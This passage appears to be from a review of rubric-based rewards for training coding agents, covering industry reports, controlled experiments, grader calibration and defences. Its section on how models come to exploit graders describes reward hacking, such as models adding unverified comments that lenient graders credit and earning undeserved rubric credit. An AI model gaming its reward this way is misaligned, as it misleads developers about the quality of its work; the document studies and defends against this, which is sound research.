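$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score and $\gamma$ is a number between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, passing runs get a reward of 0.8 to 1 and failing runs get 0 to 0.2. The rubric score can therefore rank runs within each range, but can't rank a failing run above a passing one.

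However, giving the rubric a small weight doesn't always keep its influence small. If four attempts all pass and have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.98, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.90. Han and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, which turns these into the same advantages as before, +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In such a group, the model learns as much from the rubric as it would if the rubric were the whole reward. The tests dominate only in groups where some attempts pass and others fail.

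### SWE-1.5

In October 2025, Cognition released SWE-1.5, a coding model trained partly with rubrics. Teo, Jha and colleagues argue in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that a model has no incentive to write good code if only tests determine its reward. They blame such training for "AI slop", meaning code that is too verbose or full of needless error handling.

The company started from an open-source model and trained it on tasks meant to resemble its customers' work. Senior engineers, open-source maintainers and engineering leaders helped design the tasks. Tests check correctness, rubrics cover code quality and the approach taken, and an agent uses a web browser to check that product features work from start to finish. Many tasks combine all three kinds of grading.

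Human experts also tried to trick the graders into accepting bad work, a process Cognition calls "reward hardening". Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of this exposed many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced the number of bad solutions that got through. They give no figures and say the method needs more research. The gaps they mention are in the tests, so it isn't clear how well the rubrics resisted these attempts.

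The announcement doesn't include a rubric or explain how the three grades combine into a reward. Its results cover speed, a benchmark scored by tests, and use by Cognition's own engineers, but they don't measure code quality separately. Teo and colleagues describe the training as relatively small in scale and expect larger effects on quality in later models. SWE-1.5 is therefore evidence that a company has used rubric rewards to train a product, but not that the rewards improved the code it writes.

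Cognition later trained SWE-1.6 from the same starting model with about 100 times as much computing power. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that the preview no longer wrote unnecessary tests and documentation, and that it explored a project before changing it. But it also overthought problems and checked its work excessively. It had learned to search with shell commands instead of the tools provided, because the commands were more flexible and solved tasks faster. This annoyed users because they had to approve each command. A rubric that grades only the final patch would not detect any of these new habits. Baronio and colleagues attribute them to large-scale reinforcement learning in general and don't link them to a particular reward.

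The people who write tasks for Cognition's later FrontierCode benchmark also try to fool their own rubrics. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. That figure covers FrontierCode's tests, rubrics and other checks together.

### Accounts from Cursor and Cosine

Cursor rewards its Composer 2 model for correct, succinct code that follows software engineering principles. It adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving items on its own to-do list unfinished. At times during training, the model started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for such behaviors and sometimes adds a reward to correct them.

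Cosine, which also sells a coding agent, grades quality mostly through penalties. Its *Training Against Slop* (2026) lists the faults as unnecessary complexity, duplicated logic, unused code and departures from the project's conventions. The grading takes the surrounding code into account because a function can look fine by itself and still duplicate one elsewhere in the project, as happens in patch B.

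After this training, Cosine's model scored 5.6 points higher on the company's own Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. The company calls this a gain of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. Cosine doesn't compare the result with a version of the model trained on tests alone, so some of the gain could come from extra training on coding tasks rather than from the penalties.

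### Controlled experiments

To isolate the effect of a rubric reward, an experiment has to train two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without. Few studies of coding agents have done this. Some use rubrics at another stage. For example, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses four human-written criteria to filter fine-tuning data.

Han and colleagues did make the comparison, with two sizes of Qwen3 model. For each training task, a model wrote a rubric covering which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, and whether it avoided repeating useless checks and stayed within a reasonable number of steps. A second model, trained to rank runs, scored each complete run against the rubric. One copy of each agent trained on test results alone and the other on the combined reward. The table gives the percentage of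 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each copy resolved.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

The rubric reward beat the tests-only reward by 2.7 and 2.4 points for the two models, or about 13 tasks out of 500 in each case. Part of the smaller model's gap arose because training on tests alone lowered its score. With the rubric, it finished only 1.1 points above where it started. The rubric reward did better for both models, which makes the difference more credible, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

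The agents trained with the rubric also used about 10% fewer tokens per task, as one would expect when a criterion covers the number of steps. The rubrics mostly cover where to edit and how to work efficiently, so the higher test scores may reflect better searching and debugging. Han and colleagues didn't measure readability or maintainability, and no people judged the patches.

This gap is common in research on code quality. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. The direct test would again be to have maintainers compare patches, here test-passing ones from the two copies of an agent, without knowing which copy wrote each one.

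### Two graders that choose equally well

A grader that chooses patches well can still be a bad source of rewards. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found this with two graders that read an agent's run and estimate the probability that it resolved the issue. Neither uses a rubric, but the finding also matters for rubric graders because researchers often evaluate rubric graders by how well they choose patches.

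| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing among several runs | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Effect as a training reward | Steady improvement | Training collapsed |

Calibration error is the average gap between a grader's scores and the actual success rate. For example, if 60% of the runs that score around 0.9 succeed, the gap for those runs is 0.3.

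The graders had such different effects because choosing a patch depends only on the top score, while training uses every score. If only the first of four attempts works, grader A might score them 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and grader B might score them 0.9, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.2. Either set of scores would select the working patch. But training encourages attempts that score above the average, which is 0.35 for grader A and 0.7 for grader B, so training with grader B would also encourage two of the broken attempts.

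The problem is worse when all four attempts at a task fail. Such a task doesn't affect a comparison of graders by the patches they choose, because there is no right choice. In training, though, it makes the model more likely to produce the failed attempt with the highest score.

Shum and colleagues conclude that a grader used for training needs both a good AUROC and good calibration. Grader A was better on both, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. Some calibration errors should be harmless in group-relative training. If a grader scores every attempt at a task 0.1 too high, the average also rises by 0.1, and each attempt's difference from the average stays the same. Errors are harmful when they vary between attempts at the same task.

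More training data improved calibration, reducing the error from 0.481 for a grader trained on 500 runs to 0.067 for one trained on 100,000.

The researchers then used their final grader, SWE-RM, to train a coding agent. They added its score to a base reward of 1 for a resolved task, 0 for an unresolved one and −0.5 for a run the agent didn't finish. The agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone, and was 1.5 to 2.5 points ahead on four other benchmarks. With SWE-RM's score as the only reward, the agent improved quickly at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. An agent trained with a poorly calibrated grader resolved only 12% of tasks on SWE-bench Live, compared with 20% for the agent trained on tests.

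All of these results are test scores, so they show that a good grader can help an agent write working code, but not whether it can help an agent write cleaner code. The human rankings that Gerek and colleagues suggested would be a better check on rubric scores than calibration, because rubric scores aren't meant as probabilities of passing.

### How models come to exploit graders

A model can learn to exploit a grader even if it has no information about the grader. Suppose a grader tends to accept claims in code comments without checking them, and some attempts include the comment "reuses the existing formatter". Those attempts score slightly higher, so training makes such comments more common, whether or not the code reuses anything. Raising the reward without improving the work it is supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

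*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

A model can exploit a grader's consistent errors more easily than its random ones. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so they tend to cancel out over many attempts. But if the grader favours the same features every time, the model can learn to produce more of them.

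The best measurements come from medicine and science, not code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with rubric rewards from either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met and counted those that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

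| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training, the panel judged most of the new credit from the weak grader to be undeserved. Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical answers were undeserved passes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the later one covers only new credit, but checking the grader on the untrained model's answers clearly gave little indication of the later problem.

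Scores on HealthBench showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader passed an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a loosely related statement. Peng and colleagues found that graders of coding agents also tend to accept partial evidence. Rubric rewards for code could therefore be vulnerable in the same way.

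Better grading doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. Even when the stronger grader provided the rewards, model judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because most criteria rewarded including particular content. A code rubric that mostly rewards additions, such as more tests, comments and input checks, could likewise encourage bloated patches.

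Kadam provides some evidence on code from an experiment that gave each method the same amount of compute. In one method, models revised their code in response to complaints from a static analyser, a program that looks for likely faults without running the code. Compared with generating several versions and keeping the best, revision did better only on the number of complaints, which was its target. A model judge rated the revised code lower for all four models tested. The models weren't learning from a reward, but the result shows how one measure of quality can improve while another gets worse.

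### Defences

The simplest defence is a stronger grader, though it costs more to run and still made mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. Cognition uses human experts to do this, while *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes an automated method that repairs faults in the rubrics.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies between steps. This should make it harder for the model to exploit a few weak criteria. It seems less likely to help if the grader makes the same mistake on every criterion, for example by accepting all comments as accurate.

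*Rubric Dropout* also checks for the problem by having the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the same answers every 20 steps. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one grader is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit its training grader. This check misses any mistakes that both graders share.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores were highest, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric,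 though, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

Developers can also correct a model's bad habits as they appear, as Cursor does, but only if someone notices them. Long passages of reasoning in code comments are easy to spot, but finding a slow increase in duplicated functions would require people who know the project to read samples of the model's patches throughout training.
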